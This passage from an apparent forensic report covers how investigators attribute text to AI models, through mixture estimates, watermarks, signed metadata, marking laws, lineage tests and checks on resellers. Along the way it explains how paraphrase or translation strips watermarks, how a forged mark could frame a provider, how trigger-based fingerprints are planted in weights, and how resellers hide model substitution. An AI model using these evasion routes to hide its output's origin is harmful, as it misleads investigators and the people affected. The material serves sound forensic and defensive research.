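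The 21 per cent figure is a count of labels, so correcting it requires both error rates. Pangram ran the same software on ICLR reviews from 2022 and it labelled none of the human ones as fully AI-generated, which suggests that $f$ is close to zero. The corrected share is then about $0.21/t$. This gives 23 per cent if the software catches 90 per cent of fully AI-generated reviews, and 30 per cent if it catches 70 per cent. The original figure is therefore probably too low, if anything, though Pangram has an interest in the result. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu et al., 2026) found that AI text is difficult to identify in individual reviews, so the software could be missing many of them.

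AI use in reviews has almost certainly grown, but the earlier figure of 10.6 per cent and the later figure of 21 per cent are not directly comparable. The first is the share of sentences that AI wrote or substantially changed, and the second is the share of reviews that AI wrote entirely.

### Several named models

Extending the mixture to several models is easy on paper. If $P_k(x)$ is the probability that model $k$ would produce text $x$, the investigator maximizes

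$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k P_k(x_i), \qquad \alpha_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k = 1$$

where $\alpha_k$ is model $k$'s share. People can be one of the $K$ sources. The features can be words, endings or a classifier's labels, or a watermark, the case that *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) studies.

This is the mixing equation in another form, so it too requires accurate and distinct profiles, a complete candidate list, and independent, unaltered items. Separating AI models from each other depends on much smaller differences than the single contrast needed to separate AI from human writing.

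Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, tried this on the abstracts of scientific papers. They had eleven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic revise 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using one short prompt and one long one. For each word $w$ they took the ratio $r_w$ of its actual frequency in new abstracts to the frequency they would expect from the trend before AI. They then looked for shares that satisfy

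$$r_w \approx \eta_0 + \sum_{m,p}\eta_{m,p}\,\frac{f_w^{m,p}}{f_w^0}$$

Here $\eta_0$ is the human share and $\eta_{m,p}$ is the share of text from model $m$ with prompt $p$. The word's frequency is $f_w^{m,p}$ in that text and $f_w^0$ in the original abstracts. The method chooses non-negative shares that add up to one and minimize the sum of the squared gaps over 2,741 common words. Using the expected trend is a sensible precaution because people's vocabulary changes too.

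The estimated AI share was close to zero before ChatGPT, as expected, and the share of text resembling GPT-3.5's output rose and then fell. This fits the fact that newer models have largely dropped "delve" and "intricate", which earlier versions of ChatGPT overused. An investigator who still relied on those words would conclude that AI use was falling.

The split between models is much less certain than the total. Geng and colleagues' classifiers were right about 80 to 90 per cent of the time when distinguishing between two models' abstracts, but only about 60 per cent with four. This is far below the 97 per cent for chatbots' free answers, probably because a revised abstract keeps much of its author's wording. The estimates fluctuated more when they were based on only 126 very common words, such as "the" and "of", because the models use those words similarly. Nobody knows which models were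 used on the real abstracts, so the individual shares can't be checked.

### Social media and disinformation

Studies of material closer to real incidents have measured only the total share of AI text, not each model's share. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector on text from 12 models and ran it on 2.4 million posts. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it labelled as AI rose from 1.8 to 37.0 per cent on Medium. On Quora, it rose from 2.1 per cent to a peak of 39.0 per cent in August 2023, then fell to about 20 per cent. On Reddit, it rose from 1.3 to 2.5 per cent by July 2024.

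The researchers also measured false positive rates, so their estimates can be corrected. If the detector catches 98 per cent of AI posts, in line with its overall accuracy, the correction barely changes Medium's 37.0 per cent but lowers Reddit's 2.5 per cent to about 0.8, because Reddit's false positive rate was 1.7 per cent. People may have written most of the Reddit posts labelled as AI.

The same problem affects searches for AI text in disinformation, where the share is also small. *Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) examined social media posts that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Its detectors flagged 0.93 per cent of the posts from 2021 and 1.85 per cent of those from 2023. In tests, at least 93 per cent of flagged texts had come from AI, so the researchers concluded that AI had generated or modified at least 1.7 per cent of the 2023 posts.

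That reasoning doesn't work because at least half of the texts in those tests came from AI, and false alarms make up a much larger part of what a detector flags when AI text is rare. In the researchers' test on social media posts, the detectors caught 49.9 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1.1 per cent of human ones. At those rates, if 1.85 per cent of posts are flagged, the true share is about 1.6 per cent, and fewer than half of the flagged posts are AI text. This estimate is close to the researchers' figure only because the missed AI texts roughly cancel the false alarms. Error rates from another of their tests, on a mixture of datasets, would give a share below zero. The increase from 2021 to 2023 is better evidence than the share in either year, provided the detectors' error rates stayed the same.

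Neither study breaks down its total by model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on text from 12 known models, but it labels text only as "AI" or "human". No published study appears to have estimated the shares of several named models in a collection of real incident material. Geng and colleagues' work on abstracts comes closest, but it concerns harmless editing.

### Blind trials on artificial mixtures

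Before estimating shares in a real case, an investigator should therefore find out whether the method works on mixtures of the same suspects. Liang and colleagues' tests provide the model, with the addition that the person doing the analysis shouldn't know the answers:

1. A colleague has every candidate write new texts of the kind in the case, such as false invoices, using prompts that played no part in measuring the profiles.
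2. The colleague chooses secret shares and mixes the texts into collections the same size as the real one. Some collections should be lopsided, and some should leave out a candidate entirely.
3. The analyst fixes the features and the method, estimates the shares in every collection and hands over the results.
4. The colleague reveals the true shares, and both of them look at how large the errors are and which models get confused.

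The investigator should compare the errors with what chance alone would produce. With 1,000 emails from A, B and C in the original proportions, the standard error of C's share is about 4 points. Typical errors of 10 points would mean the profiles don't fit the new prompts. If A's estimate is too high whenever B's is too low, but their sum is right, the investigator should report only their combined share.

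Collections that contain no text from a candidate model matter most to that model's provider, because they show how much text the method wrongly attributes to the model. When Liang and colleagues built their word distribution from Claude 2.1's reviews, the method estimated that 4.2 per cent of the text was Claude's in reviews that contained none. An estimate of 4 per cent in a real case would therefore be no evidence that the model was involved.

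Good results in these trials are necessary but not sufficient, because the colleague can only guess at the criminal's prompts and can only use models on the list. Repeating the trials with an older version of each model, or with a different style of prompt, can show how far the shares move when one of those guesses is wrong.

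## Watermarks as added tracers

Language models use nearly all the same words, so their ordinary output rarely contains a tracer, a feature that only one source produces. But a provider can add one with a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the model's output that the provider can later detect with a secret key.

An investigator needs only the key to check for a watermark, whereas output fingerprinting requires testing every candidate model. Unmarked text gets much the same range of detector scores whoever wrote it, so the investigator can calculate the false positive rate without profiles of the other models. If the text carries no provider's watermark, the detectors will usually find nothing, while a classifier would still return one of its candidates.

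The parallel with a chemical tracer isn't exact, because the evidence from a watermark has to build up over many words. No single word can show that a watermarked model wrote a text, since anyone could have used that word.

### Two ways to mark a text

Both schemes below act when the software picks the next token. Suppose the text so far is "Your account has been", and the model gives "suspended" a probability of 0.5, "locked" 0.3 and "blocked" 0.2.

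The green-red list has four steps:

1. A formula combines the secret key with the last few tokens and puts a random part of the vocabulary, often half, on a green list. The rest is red. The lists change with every new token.
2. The software multiplies the probability of every green token by a fixed factor, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the factor is 2 and only "locked" is green, its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.46.
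3. The software picks a token at random according to the new probabilities.
4. The detector later uses the key to rebuild each list and counts the green tokens.

If $G$ of the $n$ tokens are green, and the green list holds a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the detector computes

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The score $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the average for unmarked text. If half the vocabulary is green, 120 green tokens out of 200 give a $z$ of 2.8, which unmarked text would reach less than one time in 300. The same 60 per cent in a 50-token message gives a $z$ of only 1.4, which unmarked text would reach about one time in ten.

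The Gumbel-max method replaces the random choice of each token with one that depends on the key, without changing the model's probabilities. The key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking number $U$ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the token with the highest $U^{1/P}$, where $P$ is the token's probability.

| Candidate | $P$ | $U$ | $U^{1/P}$ |
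|---|---|---|---|
| suspended | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| locked | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| blocked | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Here "locked" wins, but another word might have won with other numbers. Over all possible numbers, each word wins with exactly the probability the model gave it. A single watermarked answer is therefore no different in quality from an unmarked one, although repeated answers to the same prompt can become more alike.

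The detector needs only the key and the text. It looks up $U$ for each token that actually appears, which is 0.81 for "locked". In unmarked text these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in marked text they tend to be high. *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* uses what statisticians call a gamma test for this scheme, which adds up

$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln(1-U_t)$$

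For 100 unmarked tokens, $S$ averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. For 100 marked tokens, $S$ would average 150 if the model had chosen between two equally likely tokens every time. But if only one token is possible, the model picks it whatever its number is, so it provides no evidence of a watermark. The green-red list has the same weakness, because doubling a green token's tiny probability rarely changes which token the model picks.

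### What a key can name

If a provider gave each model version its own watermark key, it could identify the version by checking which key matches the watermark in a text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that one key per customer would identify the customer in the same way. A provider could also use a multi-bit watermark to embed a short message, such as a version or account number. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tests messages of 16, 32 and 64 bits. Sixteen bits are enough to number about 65,000 accounts, and 32 bits over four billion.

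Each extra key adds another chance of an accidental match. If a provider tried 1,000 keys with a 1 per cent false positive rate for each, an unmarked text would match about ten of them. To keep the overall risk at 1 per cent, the provider would need stronger evidence for each key, and therefore more text. If 60 per cent of the marked tokens are green, the average score reaches the threshold at about 135 tokens with one key, 455 with 1,000 keys and 790 with a million. With a separate key for each customer, a provider could therefore in principle identify one customer among a million from a two-page letter.

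The published version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, carries no message. Anthropic uses a version of it, and *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the mark contains nothing about the user, their organisation or the conversation. Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders can't confirm this, because it depends on how the company assigns its keys. If Anthropic's description is right, police could use a mark to trace text to Anthropic but would need the company's logs to find the account.

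The mark also stays with the model when another company sells it under a different name. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services among the places where supported models mark their text. A bookshop's chatbot built on Claude would therefore produce text with Claude's mark, which identifies the model's provider but not the bookshop.

### How much of a mixed text is watermarked?

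Suppose a criminal writes part of a long letter and a watermarked model writes the rest. The police want to know the model's share. Under a green-red list, the fraction of green tokens they should expect is

$$g = (1-\varepsilon)\gamma + \varepsilon\mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{g-\gamma}{\mu-\gamma}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the watermarked share and $\mu$ is the fraction of green tokens in the watermarked part. The police know that half the vocabulary is green, and they find that 60 per cent of the letter's tokens are green. They don't know $\mu$, because it depends on how much choice the model had at each step, and so on a prompt that they have never seen.

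| Green tokens in the watermarked part | Watermarked share of the letter |
|---|---|
| 90% | 25% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% |

Each row predicts that 60 per cent of the tokens will be green, so even a much longer letter wouldn't help the police choose between the rows. They can conclude only that at least 20 per cent of the letter is watermarked, since the watermarked part can't be more than 100 per cent green.

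Li and colleagues prove in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that the watermarked share isn't identifiable under a green-red list when the model's probabilities are unknown. This remains true when $\mu$ varies from token to token, as it does in real text. Adding a slight penalty for large values of $\varepsilon$ and $\mu$ forces a single answer, but the penalty then determines what that answer is. For this letter, their formula gives 42 per cent whether the true share is 25, 50 or 100 per cent.

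The police could try to measure $\mu$ by asking the same model to write similar letters, but they would still need an accurate source profile. If 70 per cent of the tokens in those letters were green, they would report a share of 50 per cent. But if the true figure for the criminal's prompt was 65 per cent, the correct share would be 67 per cent.

The Gumbel-max method avoids this problem because the detector gets a number for every token instead of a yes or no. In unmarked text, 1 per cent of the numbers are below 0.01. Numbers this low are much rarer in watermarked text, because a token with a low number is seldom chosen. If the model always chose between two equally likely tokens, only 0.01 per cent of the numbers would be that low. Very low numbers therefore act as a tracer for the *unmarked* part of the text. If 0.5 per cent of a collection's numbers are below 0.01, about half its tokens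 are unmarked. The police can work this out without knowing the prompts.

The simplest estimate is

$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\hat F(x)}{x}$$

where $\hat F(x)$ is the fraction of numbers that are no higher than a small threshold $x$. With two equally likely tokens and a true share of 50 per cent, a threshold of 0.1 would give 45 per cent on average, and a threshold of 0.01 would give 49.5. A lower threshold reduces this bias but leaves fewer tokens to count, so the estimate varies more from sample to sample.

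The proof covers continuous statistics that meet certain conditions, including those of Gumbel-max and a related scheme called the inverse transform watermark. One condition is that no token ever has a probability of 1. Probabilities close to 1 also cause problems in practice. If a token has a probability of 0.99, its number falls below 0.01 almost as often in watermarked text as in unmarked text. Such a token looks unmarked unless the threshold is extremely low, which requires an enormous amount of text.

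Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments where three open-weight models each continued 500 news-like documents by 500 tokens, with a known proportion watermarked. Their best estimator also used other watermarked text to learn how the numbers are usually distributed. For the Gumbel-max watermark, its average error was about half a percentage point at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, which makes the models' choice of next token more predictable, the error was between 2.6 and 7.5 points. A method that labelled each token and counted the labels was off by 8 to 26 points.

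These estimates give the share of watermark measurements that are intact, not the share of words the model wrote. The list or number for each token depends on the tokens just before it. If the formula uses the previous $m$ tokens, changing one token can spoil its own measurement and those of the next $m$ tokens, or $m+1$ in total. According to *Watermarking* (2026), SynthID-Text generally uses the previous four. If someone changed 10 per cent of the tokens at scattered places, only $0.9^5$, or 59 per cent, of the measurements would survive. Rewriting one continuous passage of the same length would spoil far fewer measurements.

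### SynthID and other watermarks in use

SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities and uses the key and the preceding tokens to give them random-looking scores. Candidates with higher scores advance until one is left. The detector later averages the scores of the tokens in the text. Li and colleagues didn't analyse this scheme, so their proof doesn't show whether investigators can use it to estimate a watermarked share.

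Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. In a test of about 20 million responses, it found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers. Anthropic's list of supported models now includes the current Claude models and many older ones, though some of the older ones don't mark text reliably under every setting. In October 2026, OpenAI announced its own watermark, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) identifies as textGrain. Sharma's *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to start with ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and to offer the watermark to API customers worldwide.

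OpenAI's watermark detector catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages, but only 17 per cent after someone changes a quarter of the words, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how much each result would change the odds that the provider's model wrote a text, assuming a 1 per cent false positive rate throughout.

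| Test | Marked texts detected | Odds if the mark is found | Odds if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 200 tokens | 80% | × 80 | ÷ 5 |
| OpenAI, a quarter of words changed | 17% | × 17 | ÷ 1.2 |
| SynthID-Text, 200 tokens | 39% | × 39 | ÷ 1.6 |
| SynthID-Text, 400 tokens | 56–59% | × 56–59 | ÷ 2.3–2.4 |

Finding a watermark is strong evidence, but failing to find one is weak evidence and almost worthless if someone has edited the text. The table doesn't show that OpenAI's method is better than Google's, because the tests used different models and texts, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector instead of the trained one Google also released.

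Other schemes show the same dependence on length. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for models that contain many specialised sub-networks. Its detector found the mark in 49 to 54 per cent of 100-token texts, but only 25 to 33 per cent of 50-token texts, which are about as long as many scam messages.

Watermarks are even harder to detect in code. Nemecek and colleagues' detector did little better than chance on it, because programs were short and often left the model little choice of what to write. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. A watermark is therefore unlikely to identify the model behind a short malicious program, though a classifier trained on ordinary coding habits might.

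The false positive rate matters as much as the detection rate. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested an open-source configuration of SynthID-Text that detected only 20 per cent of marked texts and wrongly flagged 5.4 per cent of unmarked ones, including a standard sentence from typing tests. At those rates, a positive result would raise the odds that a text is marked less than fourfold. Deployed detectors may well do better, but Nemecek and colleagues note that no company has published how it calibrated its detector.

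*TextSeal* (2026) argues against using SynthID-Text's trained detector where a false positive could amount to a wrongful accusation, because the detector's results depend on its training texts. *TextSeal* instead uses a statistical test with a calculable error rate. *Watermarking* proposes audits with separate limits on false attribution and false exclusion. This would suit incident investigations, since wrongly accusing a provider and wrongly clearing one do different kinds of harm.

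No shared detector exists, so investigators have to ask each provider in turn. An unmarked text submitted to ten detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, has almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one false match. Access is limited too. Anthropic offers its text detector to eligible regulators, police forces, journalists and researchers, among others, but an ordinary recipient of a scam email can't use it.

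### When the mark is missing or misleading

Rewriting can erase a watermark because the new words no longer follow the key. In the forensic test, 58 of the 59 texts with a detectable SynthID-Text mark lost it after a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that marks usually survive light editing but not translation.

If editing lowers the detection rate, an estimate of a model's share can be far too low. Suppose model A wrote half of 1,000 long emails, and its provider's detector flags 80 per cent of A's emails and 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 405, and correcting for the error rates gives A's true share of 50 per cent, with a standard error of about 2 points. But if the criminal has changed a quarter of the words and the detection rate has fallen to 17 per cent, the detector will flag only about 90. Police who still assumed a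 rate of 80 per cent would estimate A's share at 10 per cent.

When a second watermarked model rewrites a text, the new text carries the second model's mark. Anthropic confirms that a translation by Claude has Claude's watermark, because Claude chose every word. If another model wrote a scam email in English and Claude translated it into German, the mark would identify Claude rather than the model that composed the scam.

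Lighter editing can leave two overlapping marks. Suppose model A writes a letter, model B replaces a quarter of the tokens at scattered places, and both schemes mark each token based on the four before it. About 24 per cent of A's measurements survive, and about 25 per cent of the tokens carry B's mark, so the two marks look about equally strong even though A wrote three-quarters of the letter. With separate keys, each detector might find its own mark, but nobody has settled how to check a text that has passed through several providers' models.

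A forged watermark makes a text appear to come from a model that never processed it. Someone who obtained the key, or learned enough about how the watermark works, could forge one to direct suspicion at an innocent provider. The detector can't identify the forgery because it checks only whether the text fits the key. A matching entry in the provider's logs would be much better evidence that the watermark is genuine than the detector's result.

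Public-key schemes are meant to let anyone check a mark without being able to create one. In a test of one such scheme, *DHMark* (2026), the detector recognised every unaltered 500-token text, and 80 per cent after random deletions. Public checking would help outside investigators, but most scam emails are shorter than 500 tokens.

Open-weight models are a larger gap because green-red lists, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text all depend on the software that picks the tokens. Whoever downloads a model controls that software, so the provider can't ensure that copies running elsewhere mark their output. Researchers have tried building the mark into the weights instead. *OpenStamp* (2026) proposes a watermark for open models and compares it with three existing approaches. It leaves out a fourth because, with that approach, the model either repeated itself or produced marks that were too hard to detect.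 Until such methods come into wide use, investigators can infer almost nothing from a missing watermark about whether an open-weight model wrote a text.

### Signed metadata

Images and other files can carry a signed note about where they came from. The main standard for these notes, called Content Credentials, is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The provider writes the note into the file's metadata and signs it with a private key. Anyone can then check who signed the note and whether it has changed since.

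A Content Credential can hold more information than a watermark, including how someone created or edited the file, but it is easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes and screenshots among the ways it can be lost. An investigator should therefore look for the original file rather than a copy from social media.

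OpenAI adds both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark to its images, so that one may survive if the other is lost. Google developed SynthID, but the watermark no longer shows that an image came from Google. OpenAI's public checker looks specifically for SynthID marks from OpenAI, and the result is inconclusive if it finds none.

A Content Credential can also conflict with a text watermark. If someone pastes Claude's text into a document and another company's tool then signs the file, the signature and the watermark point to different providers. Both can be correct, because the signature applies to the file as a whole and the watermark only to the pasted text.

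### What marking laws require

The laws in force in December 2026 differ on whether a mark must identify the provider.

| | What providers must mark | Must the mark name the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Text, images, audio and video | No, it only has to show that the content is AI-generated or altered |
| California | Images, audio and video from large providers, but not text | Yes, along with the system's name and version, where feasible |
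| China | Text, images, audio and video | Yes, by name or code in the hidden label; the visible label only has to show that AI was involved |

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has required machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. About 190 organisations have signed a voluntary code that accepts watermarking as one way to comply and commits them to providing detection systems. Because each provider uses its own key, a text watermark identifies the provider in practice, even though the law requires only an "AI-generated" mark.

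The EU rules exempt very short text. The code's drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Many fraudulent emails are shorter than that.

California's AI Transparency Act also requires large providers to offer detection tools, according to the think tank CEPA. As enacted in 2024, the Act requires the hidden disclosure to name the provider and system and to include the time of creation and a unique identifier. An investigator with an intact image could learn much more from this than from the EU's minimum mark, but the rule would not help trace a scam email.

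China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025 and require both visible and hidden labels. The hidden label goes in the file's metadata and includes a reference number for the content. This label could lead investigators straight to the provider's record of a generated document, but copying the text into an email doesn't copy the label.

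## Tracing a fine-tune to its family, and why relatives are hard to separate

Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out its watermark, rename it and train it further, but none of this changes which model it came from. A lineage test checks whether a suspect model descends from a particular source model by comparing their responses to the same inputs or their internal calculations.

Most lineage tests need the suspect model itself. Police could run one if they found a model on a fraudster's laptop, or if the scam's chatbot were still online. Emails alone usually aren't enough, because nobody can use them to send new prompts to the model that wrote them. The kind of access also matters, because an ordinary chatbot returns only text, some services also return token probabilities, and only someone with the weights can see the model's intermediate calculations.

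### The Model Provenance Set

The simplest rule is to name the candidate that behaves most like the suspect. That rule always gives exactly one name, even if no candidate is an ancestor, or if several are because someone fine-tuned a fine-tune. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, propose a procedure that returns a set of names, which can be empty:

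1. Give the suspect and every candidate the same unfinished sentences and record the most likely next token from each. A candidate's distance from the suspect on a sentence is 0 if the two tokens match and 1 if they don't. Another version measures how far apart the tokens are in meaning.
2. Average each candidate's distances and compare the result with the average for all the candidates still on the list:

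$$t_i = \frac{\bar L_i - \bar L}{\mathrm{SE}_i}$$

Here $\bar L_i$ is candidate $i$'s average distance, $\bar L$ is the average over all candidates, and $\mathrm{SE}_i$ is the standard error of the difference. The candidate with the lowest $t_i$ is the closest.

3. Test whether chance could explain the lowest value. For each sentence, randomly shuffle the distances among the candidates, then calculate the lowest $t_i$ again. Do this 1,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a value at least as low as the real one.
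4. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, move the closest candidate into the set and return to step 2 with the others. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose the model on the laptop disagrees with A on 40 per cent of 1,000 sentences, with B on 70 per cent, with C on 71 per cent and with a fourth model, D, on 69 per cent. If these disagreements are independent, A is about 17 standard errors closer than average, so it joins the set. D is the closest of the other three, but by less than one standard error. Shuffling produces a gap that large more than half the time, so the procedure stops with only A in the set.

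The guarantee is that, with enough sentences, the set will contain every true ancestor on the list at least 95 per cent of the time. It doesn't limit how many unrelated models the set contains, so a set of all the candidates would satisfy it. In the example, with 100,000 sentences, D's one-point lead over the average would exceed eight standard errors, and D would join A in the set although it is unrelated.

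The proof also defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect, so it fails if an unrelated model behaves more like the suspect than the real parent does. On a strict reading, it also doesn't cover a grandparent that is further from the suspect than the parent is.

The procedure worked better in practice than these objections suggest. Qiu and colleagues tested it on 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters from the model-sharing website Hugging Face. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96 per cent of cases and had 2.1 members on average, so it wrongly included roughly one model for every five to ten cases.

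But the researchers chose the other candidates at random from unrelated models, so few would have been close relatives of the true ancestors. They expect the set to grow when several candidates belong to the parent's family. They also used 100,000 sentences, and the results levelled off only somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000. Running that many sentences is easy with a model on a laptop, but the operator of a scam chatbot would probably notice so many queries.

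### What other lineage tests require

A company that kept a record of its training can use a more distinctive clue. Language models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and companies usually shuffle the data first. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, check whether a suspect model gives higher probabilities to texts that the source model saw later:

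$$\phi = \rho\bigl(\{\log \mu(x_i)\},\{r_i\}\bigr)$$

$\rho$ is the rank correlation between $\mu(x_i)$, the probability the suspect gives training text $x_i$, and $r_i$, the text's position in the source's training order. For an unrelated model, $\rho$ should be zero apart from chance variation of around $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of texts. With 10,000 texts, a correlation of 0.01 is therefore no larger than chance typically produces. With about 315,000 texts, chance would produce one that high only once in 100 million attempts.

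Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. The p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The test can even separate two models trained on the same data in different orders. But every fine-tune inherits its base model's training order, so this evidence points to the base model and not to a particular fine-tune.

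Unlike most lineage tests, the same idea can work on text alone. The company repeats the last part of training, such as the final 1 per cent, several times, shuffling the data each time. If a suspicious text is more probable under the original model than under the reruns, it probably came from the original or one of its descendants. A few hundred tokens can be enough. Another version avoids retraining by looking for phrases from different parts of the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. The police would need the company's help with either version.

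With access to a model's internals, investigators can use the effects of its safety training to identify its family. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, run harmful and harmless prompts through a model and average its internal activations for each group. The direction from one average to the other is the model's fingerprint. Fine-tunes had a similarity of 0.68 to 0.93 with their base models, where 1 means the same direction, while unrelated models scored below 0.1. The method assigned all 76 derivatives to the correct family out of six. A model with many of its weights pruned away had a similarity of only about 0.3 to its relatives.

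Other internal measures separate families less well. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how seven models with no shared ancestry represent the same inputs. After correcting a bias in the usual measure, they still found similarities of 0.61 to 0.80. Models with the same designs but random weights averaged 0.46, which suggests that training makes models more alike. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models was slightly closer to a Qwen2.5 model it doesn't descend from (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). Tang and colleagues instead propose comparing how representations change from layer to layer.

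A provider can also prepare for a dispute by planting a mark. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a provider trains a model to answer a secret trigger, such as a string of meaningless characters, with a fixed reply, such as a customer's ID. Anyone who knows the trigger can later type it into a suspect model and check for the fixed reply. Each customer's copy can have its own mark, so the method can distinguish copies that otherwise behave identically. Each mark normally requires a separate training run, so Chen and colleagues built a generator that turns a written description of the mark directly into changes to the weights.

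Planted marks don't always survive later changes to a model. In a comparison by Xu and Sheng, two marking methods retrieved the secret reply in 52.1 and 58.3 per cent of tests on modified models. Xu and Sheng were promoting a rival method, but if the figures are typical, a missing reply is only weak evidence that a model does not descend from the marked one.

Finally, some tests need only ordinary replies from the suspect. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for multiple-choice questions that the source model reliably gets wrong in an unusual way. The test asks the suspect 40 such questions, four times each, with the options in a different order each time. In one example, a fine-tune of Qwen-2.5-7B chose the same option as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10.

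Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. Four older tests did little better than chance when the source was a base model, because many of the suspects received their prompts in a different format. At Stemma's 1 per cent false-match rate, checking a suspect against 100 candidates would still produce about one false match. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using the test as the only basis for attribution.

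| Test | What the investigator needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Model Provenance Set | Next tokens from the suspect and every candidate, for tens of thousands of sentences | Both ancestors found in 96% of cases, with 2.1 names on average |
| Order of training data | The source's training record and the suspect's token probabilities | p-value of about $10^{-8}$ or less for all but six of over 40 fine-tunes |
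| Refusal behaviour | The internals of both models | 76 of 76 derivatives assigned to the right family |
| Planted marks | A mark planted before release, and replies from the suspect | Secret reply retrieved in 52–58% of tests on modified models |
| Stemma | The source's token probabilities and 160 replies from the suspect | 87.8% of related pairs found, with 1% false positives |

### Does the interface serve the model it advertises?

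Sometimes investigators suspect a service that claims to run a well-known model. Resellers offer cheap access to such models and can increase their profit by sending requests to a cheaper one. The deploying company's log would then contain the name of the model the company paid for, even though a different model produced the harmful output.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model interfaces from three of the resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right about 84 per cent of the time through Google's own interface, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. The team cautions that lower accuracy shows that a service differs from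 the official one, but not why. A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution, but it doesn't prove it or show that the reseller intended to deceive anyone.

A reseller can also substitute only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) analyses a service that sends each request to the substitute with probability $\rho$, so its output is a mixture of two sources. A small $\rho$ is harder to detect but still saves the reseller money. The test must also allow for legitimate differences, because a provider may choose its own temperature or system prompt without telling customers.

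Recent audits report high detection rates. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions near the edge of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model tends to give a different answer. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and wrongly flagged none of 16 honest services, though with so few honest cases the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 17 per cent. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools models choose and detected a difference in all 630 pairs of models tested. It does not compare text because a provider's system prompt can make an honest service look like a substitute.

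Long conversations can also make it harder to identify a model by its style. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, tested a reseller's trick in which the advertised model answers the first four messages and a cheaper one takes over. The cheaper model imitates the style of the earlier answers. A classifier's detection rate fell from 97 to 72 per cent when a DeepSeek model replaced Claude Sonnet, and from 87 to 54 per cent when the replacement was Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company. Someone who uses style to attribute a harmful message late in such a conversation may therefore name the model that wrote the first answers.

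The opposite error, flagging a genuine model, also occurs. One check asks for random choices, such as a coin flip or a digit, because models have characteristic preferences, but these preferences change during a conversation. When Tian compared long conversations with the same model's answers in new ones, the check wrongly flagged Sonnet 28 per cent of the time and Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, every time.

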